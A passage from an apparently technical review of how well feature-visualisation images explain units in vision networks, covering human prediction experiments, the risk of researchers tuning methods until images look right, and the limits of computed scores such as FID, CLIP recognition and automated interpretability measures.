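*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare six vision transformers, with about 900 descriptions per network for some 300 sparse autoencoder features. Average similarity was highest (0.519) for a network trained on labelled photographs and lowest (0.433) for DINOv2, a widely used network that learned without labels. But people were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in those of any other network. Confidence and agreement were only weakly correlated across the six networks (0.30), though six is too few to estimate a correlation well. Still, the result casts doubt on settling disagreements by taking the most confident description.

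Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, together with nine photographs and heatmaps that marked where the feature was active. They could have agreed from the photographs alone, so the scores do not show how readable the synthetic images were. People agreed more about networks whose features respond to small, well-defined regions. They might therefore also agree more about early convolutional units, which depend on small patches, but the study covered only the last layer of each network.

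An average similarity of 0.519 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's descriptions of different units are. This matters most for early layers. If everyone wrote "lines" for each of 50 edge detectors, agreement about every unit would be perfect, but nobody could tell the units apart from the descriptions. A more useful measure would subtract the average similarity between descriptions of different units from the average similarity between descriptions of the same unit. In this example, both averages are 1, so the difference is 0. An embedding model may also give "vertical stripes" and "horizontal stripes" a high similarity score, even though the units they describe respond to different images.

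### When researchers adjust the method until the images look right

In *Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization*, an essay for a reading group at Explainable Intelligent Systems, Crook (2021) points out that the images result from two kinds of adjustment. The computer adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's response. Researchers adjust the method and keep the changes that make the images easier for them to understand. Several researchers cited above did this openly. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose their generator's settings by image quality, and Cadena and colleagues chose a threshold after looking at the images.

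Crook compares this with a problem in psychology. Someone who analyses the same data in enough ways will eventually find an effect that looks significant. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. Psychologists therefore distinguish exploratory research, in which they can try many analyses, from confirmatory research, in which they fix the analysis in advance. In Crook's comparison, the network corresponds to the data, the visualisation method to the analysis, and the researcher's feeling that an image makes sense to the significance threshold.

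If the comparison holds, the images cannot confirm that a network has learned features people can understand, because researchers would have kept adjusting the method if the images had looked like nonsense. A clear image alone also cannot confirm a guess about what its unit does.

The 64% figure doesn't carry over directly, because researchers usually choose one group of settings for many units and don't adjust them for each unit until something appears. The risk is instead that a whole method becomes popular because it makes images look familiar, whether or not the familiar parts affect the units.

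The argument also affects some results more than others. Gale and colleagues used default settings that the generator's developers had chosen with realism in mind. This preference for realism should have made objects more common in the images, so it can't easily explain why so few hidden units produced a recognisable one. It does make the high figures for output units less certain, although the names for those units did match classes that the researchers knew in advance.

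Crook accepts that exploration is a legitimate first step. Without some way of looking around inside a network, researchers would have few hypotheses to test. But they then need to test those hypotheses in ways that could prove them wrong. Cammarata and colleagues did so with the curve detectors, and further images and photographs corrected the first impression of the fur unit. In both cases the first image was useful because it suggested a hypothesis to test, whether or not that hypothesis was right.

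This reply applies only to units that someone has tested. Testing the curve detectors took months, while a single publication may contain images for thousands of channels. Researchers are also more likely to follow up an image that suggests a clear hypothesis. Even if every such hypothesis were correct, that would not show that most units are understandable. To show that, researchers would have to choose units at random and fix the settings and the questions before looking at the images.

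Some scholars of visual culture make a more basic objection, that an image becomes less representative of the network as it becomes more legible. They use the term "perceptual bias" for the gap between how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how it really does. People expect objects to hold together in space, for example, but a network may spread one object over many units and use the same units for other objects. Constraints make the image look more familiar without changing the network. On this view, viewers should treat the image as an illustration rather than a kind of photograph.

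This is a reasonable warning about strong constraints, but it goes too far as a general rule. Some of the noise in an unconstrained image comes from pooling and strides, and early layers can give clear images with very little constraint.

The same scholars use the images to look for oddities in training data. They made class images for Inception V3, a later relative of Inception V1, and picked out some that looked strange. The "fence" image showed people behind the fence, and the scholars found a few such scenes among the 1,300 training photographs for that class. The "sunglasses" image had landscapes reflected in the lenses, and the training photographs included many close-ups of sunglasses that also showed the surroundings. The scholars first thought the landscapes were deserts, but the photographs did not support that.

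## Can people predict a unit's response from its image?

People can agree on what an image shows and still be wrong about the unit, so researchers test whether they can predict its response. They show people the feature-visualisation images for a unit, then two new photographs, and ask which photograph activates the unit more. The unit's response to each photograph is a number, so every answer is right or wrong, and someone who guesses is right half the time. People don't have to put the pattern into words, so the test also suits units that respond to stripes or textures with no common name.

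Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues were the first to test whether people could predict the responses of units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Earlier studies had asked people to predict only a network's final decisions. Each trial concerned one channel of Inception V1. In the full version, participants saw reference images that produced a very high response on one side of the screen and reference images that produced a very low response on the other. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method of Olah and colleagues, or dataset examples. Between the two sets were two new photographs, called query images, one of which produced a very high response and the other a very low response. Participants picked the one they thought produced the high response, rated their confidence,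 and then saw the correct answer.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could to find an upper limit on how much the images help. Out of 50,000 photographs ranked by response, the high-response queries were between 91st and 110th, and the low-response queries were among the bottom 20. The researchers measured responses before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the low-response photographs were the ones that suppressed the channel most, not just ones that failed to activate it.

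### Synthetic images against photographs

Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels from nine layers. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs from the dataset. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were more confident with the photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did no better with the synthetic images.

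The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them without expertise, and used 80 channels. Unlike the first, it varied how many reference images people saw.

| Experiment | Reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with dataset examples | Share known, synthetic | Share known, dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine high, nine low | 82% | 92% | 64% | 84% |
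| Second | Nine high, nine low | 72% | 91% | 44% | 82% |
| Second | One high | 64% | 73% | 28% | 46% |

The last two columns correct for guessing. Suppose people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the rest. They then get half of the rest right too, so

`accuracy = k + (1 - k)/2`, which gives `k = 2 × accuracy - 1`

Dividing trials into those where participants knew the answer and those where they guessed gives only a rough estimate, because people often have a hunch that falls between the two. By this estimate, participants who saw a single synthetic image, which is how many publications present a unit, learned little from it and knew the answer in just over a quarter of the trials.

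Adding more images helped, and so did adding images with a low response. Dataset examples gained more from both than synthetic images did.

Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), although with 23 participants the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The result suggests that researchers can recruit participants for later studies online instead of looking for specialists.

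The first experiment also addressed the worry that publications show only the best images. Olah and colleagues, or the researchers themselves, had picked nine of its 45 channels for their interpretable images. People did slightly better on these than on channels chosen at random, but the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the two kinds of reference image (p = 0.035). All nine came from the same type of branch within their layers, so hand-picking may not be the only reason for the difference.

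Accuracy varied a lot between channels. For one channel in mixed4d, a layer near the middle of the network, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with dataset examples. For one in mixed5b, the last layer tested, the result was the other way round. The easiest channels seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. The hardest had very varied reference images, or patterns that matched no familiar concept.

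Borowski and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from -100 to +100, how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs that activate a channel. Ratings for the three hand-picked channels varied widely and averaged near neutral. After the second experiment, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three channels. In interviews, a few people called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide.

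People can therefore use images that they do not find intuitive. Three channels are too few for a close comparison, but participants scored 72% or 82% with images they rated neutral, which suggests that asking whether an image looks meaningful is a poor substitute for testing whether people can predict a unit's response from it. When the researchers themselves looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly, for reasons "unclear to us".

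### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The dataset examples and the query images came from the same collection and the same extreme end of the channel's responses. If all nine examples show dogs on grass, a person can pick the query with a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass, which they couldn't do with synthetic images.

Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles photographs, so testing them on photographs is fair. This is a good defence of the result as a measure of usefulness, but it does not settle whether people learned what causes the response, which synthetic images are supposed to show better.

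Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second test of whether people can predict a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering part of it. In one version the square was where it reduced the response most, and in the other it was where the response stayed highest. Participants had to pick the version with the higher response. If the photograph showed a bird on a branch, one version might hide the bird and the other the branch. A person who knew that the unit responds to birds would choose the version that shows the bird.

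Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both kinds, or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

In the blurred photographs, only the most important patch was sharp, which should have made the task easier. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants.

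The large advantage of dataset examples disappeared in this test, so part of that advantage probably came from their resemblance to the query images. The synthetic images had no advantage either, although the test should have favoured them if they isolate causes. They raised accuracy from 60% to 67%, less than a fifth of the way to a perfect score. Simple rules did nearly as well without any reference images. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63%, and so did always choosing the version whose square covered the plainer area.

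Accuracy with all four kinds of reference image was close to the control group's, so the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. The square covering part of a photograph can hide several things at once, such as a bird and half the branch, and in some photographs the two versions produced similar responses from the unit. Accuracy tended to be higher when the responses differed more. Participants agreed with each other only moderately, with kappa values of at most 0.40, and those who saw synthetic images were relatively inconsistent.

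The test can detect differences between visualisation methods in some settings. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version with 174 participants and units from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class. Both the visualisation method and the choice of network significantly affected accuracy.

### Larger networks and harder pairs

Both of the Tübingen group's first studies used Inception V1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might have clearer units, because with more units, each one may not have to respond to as many different things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave the original prediction test to more than 1,900 people online for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. The networks ranged from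 Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million.

People were no better at predicting units' responses in networks that were larger, trained on more data, or more accurate at classification. With dataset examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newer designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than for Inception V1. With synthetic images, their accuracy may even have fallen as the networks got better at classification.

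Synthetic images were less helpful than dataset examples in all seven networks where the researchers compared them. The researchers left out the two transformers because they found no sound way to make coherent images for these networks. In the other networks, they adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each unit, so the poor results are not simply due to settings designed for Inception V1. Synthetic images helped significantly more for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard version, though still less than dataset examples. The improvement fits Wong and colleagues' earlier report of clearer images from adversarially trained networks.

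The 80% accuracy depends on extreme query images. The researchers repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. Accuracy with dataset examples fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With synthetic images, a small increase in difficulty brought accuracy close to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not necessarily easy to predict in the harder ones.

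A calculation with stripes shows how someone can pass the easy test with a badly wrong idea of the unit. Suppose a unit's response to stripes is

`a = cos²(d)`

where d is the angle between the stripes and the unit's preferred direction. The unit prefers vertical stripes, at 90°, but a viewer believes that it prefers 60°. An easy pair contrasts vertical stripes, with a response of 1, with horizontal ones, with a response of 0. The viewer expects 0.75 and 0.25, and chooses correctly. A harder pair has stripes at 80° and 55°. The true responses are 0.97 and 0.67, but the viewer expects 0.88 and 0.99, and chooses wrongly.

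The problem is worst for early layers, where many units differ only in angle, width or colour. The easy test can show that a person knows roughly which kind of stripe a unit responds to, but not that they could tell it apart from similar units.

The harder test would be unfair if moderate responses came from a different kind of behaviour than the extreme responses in the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the responses and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This suggests the test is fair but doesn't prove it, because a polysemantic unit could respond strongly to one pattern and moderately to another, and the two sets of responses could still merge into one smooth curve. Even then, an investigator who relied on the extreme images would miss the second pattern, so the failure would still matter in practice.

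### Single units and learned directions

If a unit mixes several patterns, even a perfect set of images for it will be confusing. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find it easier to predict a learned direction, a combination of units that stands for a single pattern, than a single unit. They started from 80 units across the layers of ResNet-50 and took the 300 photographs that activated each unit most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, in which patterns can add to each other but never cancel, to describe the layer's activity on those photographs as sums of ten patterns. For each unit, they kept the pattern that was most often the strongest of the ten.

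One group of participants saw dataset examples for the units and another saw examples for the directions. In the first experiment, people chose correctly in 78.8% of trials for units and 83.5% for directions. In a second experiment, which chose low-response images more strictly, the figures were 76.2% and 85.1%. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar advantage in AlexNet for principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most.

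The comparison favours directions in one respect. The researchers kept only the most common of ten patterns, so its examples should look more alike than those for a unit that responds to several patterns. A person who understands the direction may still be unable to predict how the unit responds to the other patterns. This does not undermine the conclusion that directions are easier to understand, but a full account of a layer would also need its less common directions.

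In a 2026 revision of the study, the researchers added VGG16, a smaller relative of VGG-19. They could not detect that ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when they used single units, but the difference was clear when they used learned directions. They attribute this to ResNet-50 having more mixed units. The nine-network comparison used only single units, so it may also have missed such differences.

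In a further experiment in the 2024 version, the researchers replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with synthetic images made with MACO, the method that keeps the magnitudes of natural images fixed. Accuracy was 74.1% for units and 80.0% for directions, significantly lower than in the second experiment. This result seems to count against the common advice to look at both kinds of image together. But participants also saw four fewer photographs on each side, which may have lowered their accuracy more than the synthetic images did. To find out whether synthetic images add anything, one would have to show them alongside all nine photographs.

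### Choosing by elimination

In a test with two options, a person can find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. In an example from Colin and colleagues, the low-response images make it obvious that the unit does not detect monkeys. A participant can then reject the query image that contains a monkey, even though it is hard to say what the high-response images have in common.

Their second experiment tried to prevent this by taking each trial's low-response photographs from the same classes as the high-response ones, or from related classes if there were too few. Accuracy for single units in the last group of layers then dropped sharply. The overall change was not significant, and the researchers thought that their control had only partly worked. Even so, the drop suggests that the ordinary prediction test may make late layers look easier to understand than they are. Late units tend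 to respond to particular classes, which are easy to recognise and rule out.

In their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues measured the effect of elimination directly. They repeated the test for two of the networks from the nine-network study but replaced the high-response reference images with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by response. People can learn almost nothing from these about what activates a unit, so they should have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

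The researchers argue that this reverses an earlier ranking. ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its new baseline while the transformer was about 26 points above its own. The conclusion depends on subtracting the baselines. A score that starts at 60% has less room to rise than one that starts at 53.6%, and kappa corrects for this by dividing by the room that is left:

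`(83 - 60)/(100 - 60) = 0.58` for ResNet-50

`(80 - 53.6)/(100 - 53.6) = 0.57` for the transformer

By this measure the two networks are practically equal. The safer conclusion is that small differences between networks in this test mean little.

Ruling out an answer also takes some knowledge. Someone who knows that monkeys suppress a unit's response understands something about the unit, and the weights of early units show that what lowers a response can be as important as what raises it. But a person can know this without understanding the high-response images, so a correct answer reached this way should not count as evidence that those images are clear.

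To avoid elimination altogether, the 2026 study asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where a sparse autoencoder feature was active. The researchers compared each click with a heatmap that estimates how much each part of the photograph matters to the feature. If p is the share of the heatmap with lower values than the clicked point, and m is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

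`0.5 × p/m` when p is below m, and `0.5 + 0.5 × (p - m)/(1 - m)` otherwise

A click on a spot of average activity scores 0.5 and a click on the most active spot scores 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six networks scored from 71 (DINOv2) to 86 (a transformer trained on labelled photographs). People did better with networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would not always average 0.5. For a feature active in one small region, m might be 0.8, because most of the photograph is below the average, and random clicks would then average 0.35. They would average 0.5 for a more evenly spread feature with m at 0.5. This makes the result for well-defined features more convincing, since random clicks would have scored lower on them. However, people may have been helped by a tendency to click on the main object. In the test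 with covered photographs, a rule based on the main object beat chance without using any information about the unit.

Participants saw photographs alongside each synthetic image, as in the same study's description task, so the scores do not show how much the synthetic images themselves helped.

### Early layers against late ones

Borowski and colleagues found fairly high accuracy in most layers, for both synthetic images and dataset examples. Only the lowest layer they tested, mixed3a, and the highest, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder. They had expected synthetic images to be most useful in the lower layers, but the results didn't show this pattern. With ten people and five channels per layer, each figure is based on 50 answers, so a true accuracy of 82% could easily be measured as ten points higher or lower by chance.

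The second experiment used only every other layer, so mixed3a and mixed5b supplied two fifths of its channels instead of two ninths. This may partly explain why accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. If the two layers were also harder with dataset examples, it cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy with dataset examples hardly changed.

For one channel in mixed3a, the photographs made it clear that it mattered whether stripes were horizontal or vertical, but the direction of the lines in the synthetic images looked random. Seven of ten people still chose correctly with the synthetic images, compared with eight with the photographs. The researchers suspect that the problem came from the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ, and from settings they had not adjusted for each layer. If so, the channel was harder to interpret because of how they made the images,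 not because of the channel itself.

The test with covered photographs included 18 units, one for each combination of nine layers and two types of branch. The only unit on which people scored clearly below chance was in the second layer, and one of the easiest was in the eighth. Eighteen units are too few to establish a trend across layers. The test is also probably a poor fit for early layers, where a channel's average response combines thousands of small patches. If a texture fills the photograph, a square covers about the same amount of texture in any position, so the two versions differ little. The square's border also adds new edges, which could activate an edge detector.

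The nine-network study has more data on depth, but only for dataset examples. Zimmermann and colleagues skipped the first convolutional layers, because researchers can display those filters directly. In seven of the nine networks, they found no significant correlation between a layer's position and how well people predicted its units. In the other two, a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on 400 million images with captions, accuracy rose with depth, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.64. The researchers suggest that training on so much data may make late layers clearer and early ones less clear.

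Colin and colleagues found that the advantage of learned directions over single units in people's predictions grew with depth in ResNet-50. Read in the usual way, their statistical model implies that people got better at predicting directions in later layers, while their accuracy for single units hardly changed. They also found that hiding the part of a photograph that mattered to a direction lowered the network's class scores more than hiding the part that mattered to a unit, except in the first group of layers. Early units may therefore be reasonable to visualise, even in a network whose late units are badly mixed.

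None of these results shows that early units are generally harder to predict, but few of them concern synthetic images. The layer-by-layer evidence for synthetic images on their own comes from about two dozen channels in mixed3a and mixed3b, which follow Inception V1's first three convolutional layers.

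## What do computed scores measure, and what do they miss?

Prediction experiments with people are slow and expensive. The comparison of nine networks cost at least 12,000 US dollars and covered only 767 units. Researchers who propose a new way of making the images therefore usually report scores that a computer can calculate, but they have not agreed on which ones. An output unit has a class name, so researchers can check whether a person or a classifier recognises a tiger in an image made for "tiger". For a hidden unit, nobody knows in advance what the image should show, and if the unit is in an early layer, there may be no word for what it responds to.

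In 2019, Nguyen and colleagues called for rigorous ways to evaluate feature-visualisation images. In 2023, Fel and colleagues published three scores with MACO and described them as the first attempt at a systematic evaluation. All three scores apply only to output units.

For any unit, an image can be scored by how strongly the unit responds to it. This score is a poor measure of quality by itself, because unconstrained noise can produce a very high response. It works better as a requirement that images must meet before they are compared in other ways.

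### Scores that need a class

Class accuracy is the share of images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. An image that fails this test is suspect, but passing proves little, since the noise that Nguyen and colleagues made for "bell pepper" also passes. Görgün and colleagues found that images made with a method called Plug-In Inversion scored 100% on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, but a second model recognised the intended class in only 2% of them.

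That second model was CLIP, which learned to match images with text from photographs and their captions. The researchers wrote 80 short descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a tiger", and averaged the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for them. CLIP then assigned each synthetic image to the closest of the 1,000 classes. This score is closer to what a person would recognise, because an image that exploits a quirk of the visualised network will not necessarily score well with CLIP. But if the network relies on an odd feature, an image that shows that feature faithfully may get a low score.

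Fel and colleagues' transferability score uses the same idea with six other classifiers. For FlexiViT, they recognised 64% to 96% of the images made with MACO and 25% to 61% of those made with the older Fourier method. However, classifiers trained on the same photographs may all rely on the same misleading cue, so an image could transfer well because it contains that cue.

Other scores measure resemblance to photographs. The plausibility score is the distance from a synthetic image to the nearest photographs of its class, measured by activity in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares two whole sets of images. A classifier processes both sets, and the score compares the averages and the variation of the activity in one of its late layers. For a single feature with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

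`FID = (m₁ - m₂)² + (s₁ - s₂)²`

The full FID also compares how the features vary together. A lower score is better, but even a score of 0 does not mean that the images match. Suppose there is only one feature, and it is 0 for half of the photographs and 2 for the rest. For the synthetic images, it is 0.5 for 80% and 3 for the other 20%. Both sets have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is 0, although no synthetic image has the same value as any photograph.

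Fel and colleagues left methods with learned generators out of their comparison because a generator trained on photographs will inevitably do well on plausibility and FID. This is fair to the other methods, but the same reasoning implies that a good score may come from the constraint on the images and reveal little about the unit.

The scores can be checked against a prediction experiment in which 174 people saw images for output units. MACO beat the Fourier method on all three scores, and people also made better predictions with its images. The Fourier images gave no detectable advantage over seeing no images. The scores agreed less well with people's performance when comparing networks. MACO's images had a better (lower) FID for a vision transformer (242) than for a network of the ResNet family (313), but people found the transformer significantly harder to predict than ResNet-50. Transferability,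 unlike FID, favoured the ResNet.

### VITAL and the matching of distributions

The comparison that included Plug-In Inversion comes from Görgün and colleagues' work on their own method, VITAL, and shows how much the choice of score matters. VITAL matches a synthetic image to a set of reference images rather than maximising a response. It changes the synthetic image until the activity it causes inside the network has a similar distribution to the activity the references cause. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches, each from a different photograph, that activate the unit most.

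The method compares one channel at a time by sorting. Suppose a channel responds to the synthetic image with 4, 0, 3 and 5 at four positions, and to a photograph with 0, 6, 1 and 0. Sorted, these are (0, 3, 4, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 6). The method pairs the values by rank and averages the squared differences:

`loss = (0² + 3² + 3² + 1²)/4 = 4.75`

To reduce the loss, the search must weaken the two middling responses and strengthen the highest one. A pattern repeated across the image produces many high responses in the same channel, so the loss discourages repetition unless the photographs are repetitive too. If there are several references, the method first averages their sorted values.

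Sorting discards the positions, so the loss is the same wherever in the image a response occurs. This may partly explain why VITAL has trouble with complicated arrangements. The researchers acknowledge unrealistic structure in an image of a Persian cat, and people found the images for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner" hard to interpret.

Hidden units raise another problem: their reference patches also contain things that appear alongside what the unit responds to. Patches for a unit that detects birds' beaks may contain grass, for example. VITAL therefore multiplies each response by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, calculated by working backwards through the network from that unit (layer-wise relevance propagation). In one example, an earlier channel responded strongly to the background behind an animal's ear, but its relevance to an ear-detecting unit was low, and the background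 mostly disappeared from the image.

Relevance can also remove things that people would want to see. When the researchers applied it to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed the cap and the colour of the spores but not the stem. They describe a trade-off between making an image readable and making it faithful to what the network uses. They left relevance out of their main class images, so those images are the most likely to keep accompanying details.

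### Which method wins depends on the score

The researchers made three images for each of the 1,000 classes with every method. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Images | Class accuracy | FID (lower is better) | CLIP's first choice is right | Right class among CLIP's first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% | 29.7% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 36 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
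| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Photographs | – | – | 69.1% | 92.2% |

DeepInversion, a method from 2020, raises the class score while pulling the average and variance of each channel towards values the network stored during training. It has the best class accuracy and FID, but CLIP recognises more than twice as many of VITAL's images.

DeepInversion has an advantage on the first two scores because it optimises the class score directly, and the FID here uses the late activity of ResNet-50, whose statistics DeepInversion also tries to match. VITAL benefits in a similar way, as the researchers acknowledge. Neither method used CLIP to make its images, so the CLIP score is better evidence that people will recognise them.

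Class accuracy is also insensitive to large changes in the images. DeepInversion makes its images in batches. When the researchers reduced the batch from 64 images to one, accuracy stayed at 100%, but CLIP's recognition rate fell from 30% to 5% and the FID rose from 36 to 124.

The FID ranking of two methods can reverse when a different network supplies the features. For images made from DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier, DeepInversion has a better (lower) FID than VITAL on DenseNet's own features, 0.20 against 0.27, but VITAL has the better FID on ResNet-50's features, 79 against 93. According to the main text, all the scores use ResNet-50's features, but the numbers in its table match those the appendix lists for each network's own features. FID values in that table therefore can't be compared across networks.

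Görgün and colleagues also varied the number of reference photographs. Using five instead of 50 improved the FID from 59 to 40 but lowered CLIP's recognition rate from 67% to 58%, so the two scores rank these settings in opposite order.

In the most revealing test, the researchers added photographs from other classes to the reference set. With 20 of these photographs, class accuracy was still 99.9%, but CLIP's recognition rate dropped to 47% and the FID rose to 113. The reference photographs evidently affect the image, and the network's classification doesn't reveal when some of them are wrong. The same could happen with an ordinary reference set if most photographs of a class share an irrelevant background. CLIP might then give the image a good score, because the background is typical of the class.

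CLIP recognised 68% of VITAL's images for a large vision transformer, compared with 65% of the real photographs, all of which the transformer had classified correctly. An image built from the average statistics of 50 photographs may be more typical of its class than most photographs are, and therefore easier to name. Being easy to name is not evidence that the image shows what the network relies on.

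MACO's poor results should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers also made its images at 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224 and found the larger ones easier to read, yet class accuracy fell from 29% to 2% and CLIP's recognition rate fell from 13% to 2%. They concluded that the improvement was subjective, but the scores may have fallen because of a change in scale. MACO optimises random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, so when a classifier is given the whole image, the patterns are much smaller than they were during optimisation.

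### What people thought of VITAL's images

Fifty-eight volunteers took part in a three-part study. In the first part, they rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected a given class name, for ten classes. In the second, they rated how well images for ten hidden units matched the patches that most activate each unit. In the third, they described nine class images in their own words without knowing the class, and a text-embedding model compared the descriptions with the class names.

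VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, the researchers report that it received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion. Even at the 5th percentile, VITAL's similarity was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The free descriptions are the strongest part of this evidence because the participants had no label to guide them, and the descriptions agree with CLIP's ranking. The ratings for hidden units are much weaker evidence. VITAL, unlike MACO, uses the most activating patches as references, and the participants judged how closely its images resembled patches of the same kind. A high rating shows that VITAL summarises the dataset examples well, but someone who already has those examples may learn nothing more from the summary.

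A second study, with 42 people, used the prediction test with partly covered photographs. For nine hidden units, participants chose correctly in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. If every participant saw each unit once, with the methods rotated between groups, they gave 120, 112 and 110 right answers out of 126. These differences are small, and the researchers report no comparison group that took the test without visualisations. In the earlier study with covered photographs, people scored only 67% with synthetic images, so the trials here were probably much easier. For four output units, participants scored 100% with both VITAL and DeepInversion, although the two methods had differed widely when measured with CLIP.

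### Scores for units without a class

Görgün and colleagues also compared how strongly 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 respond to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. Their score, AUC, is the share of all possible pairs of a synthetic image and a photograph in which the synthetic image produces the higher response. The averages were 0.26 for MACO, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.56 for VITAL. MACO's images therefore produced the lower response in about three quarters of the pairs, although MACO is designed to maximise the response and VITAL is not. Either the constraints reduced the response or the settings did not suit these units. In both cases, the images do not show the patterns that activate the units most.

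Zhou and colleagues used two scores that judge how good an image looks without comparing it to anything, called QualiCLIP and NRQM. Higher is better on both. For their 100 sparse autoencoder features, the scores disagreed about the two older methods:

| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| The same, with a diffusion model trained only on faces | 0.48 | 6.74 |

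MACO scores higher than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP and far lower on NRQM, while the four human raters scored the two almost equally. For a single feature that looks like a wing, both metrics ranked the two methods in the opposite order.

In the last row, images from a diffusion model trained only on faces beat MACO's on both scores, even though such a model is an odd choice for illustrating randomly chosen features. Neither score depends on which unit the image is meant to show, so an attractive image of the wrong thing can score well.

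AI models can also rate the images. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rate how clear a common theme was in sets of four images, for 100 single neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features. The neurons averaged 2.24 out of 4, with 28% scoring above 2.5, while the features averaged 2.90, with 74% above 2.5. This method needs no class name, but the result can depend on the rater. In the earlier comparison of methods, Gemini's ratings clearly favoured MACO over DiffExplainer, but those of GPT-5.4 and the average human rater did not.

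*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures computed from a unit's example images. Another model first converts the examples into a representation of their meaning. "Clarity" then measures how easily a common theme can be seen, and "polysemanticity" measures whether the examples have several distinct meanings. These measures describe how coherent the examples are, which helps in finding units with mixed meanings, but coherent examples can still share an irrelevant background.

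### Replacing the people in the prediction test

A score that automates the prediction test comes closer to measuring whether an explanation is useful. In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict how well people would do from simple properties of a unit's activity, such as its sparsity or whether it had a clear local peak, but neither was a useful guide. The machine interpretability score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) predicted people's performance successfully by comparing the images themselves.

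They used DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. The calculation for one trial has three steps:

1. Measure the average similarity of each query image to the nine high-response reference images and to the nine low-response ones.
2. For each query, subtract the second average from the first. Call the result D₊ for the query with the high response and D₋ for the other.
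3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, `p = σ((D₊ - D₋)/0.16)`, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The score is the average of p over 20 trials with different images. The researchers set the constant 0.16 using 5% of the units for which they had human results. They print the constant as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed 0.66. They report averages of 0.99, so they presumably divided by it.

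Suppose the high-response query has a similarity of 0.6 to the high-response references and 0.3 to the low-response ones, while the low-response query has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then D₊ is 0.3, D₋ is -0.1, and p is 0.92. If the high-response query is instead equally similar to both sets, so that D₊ is 0, but the low-response query is much more similar to the low-response references, so that D₋ is -0.4, p is still 0.92. Like the human test, the score therefore gives credit for choosing by elimination.

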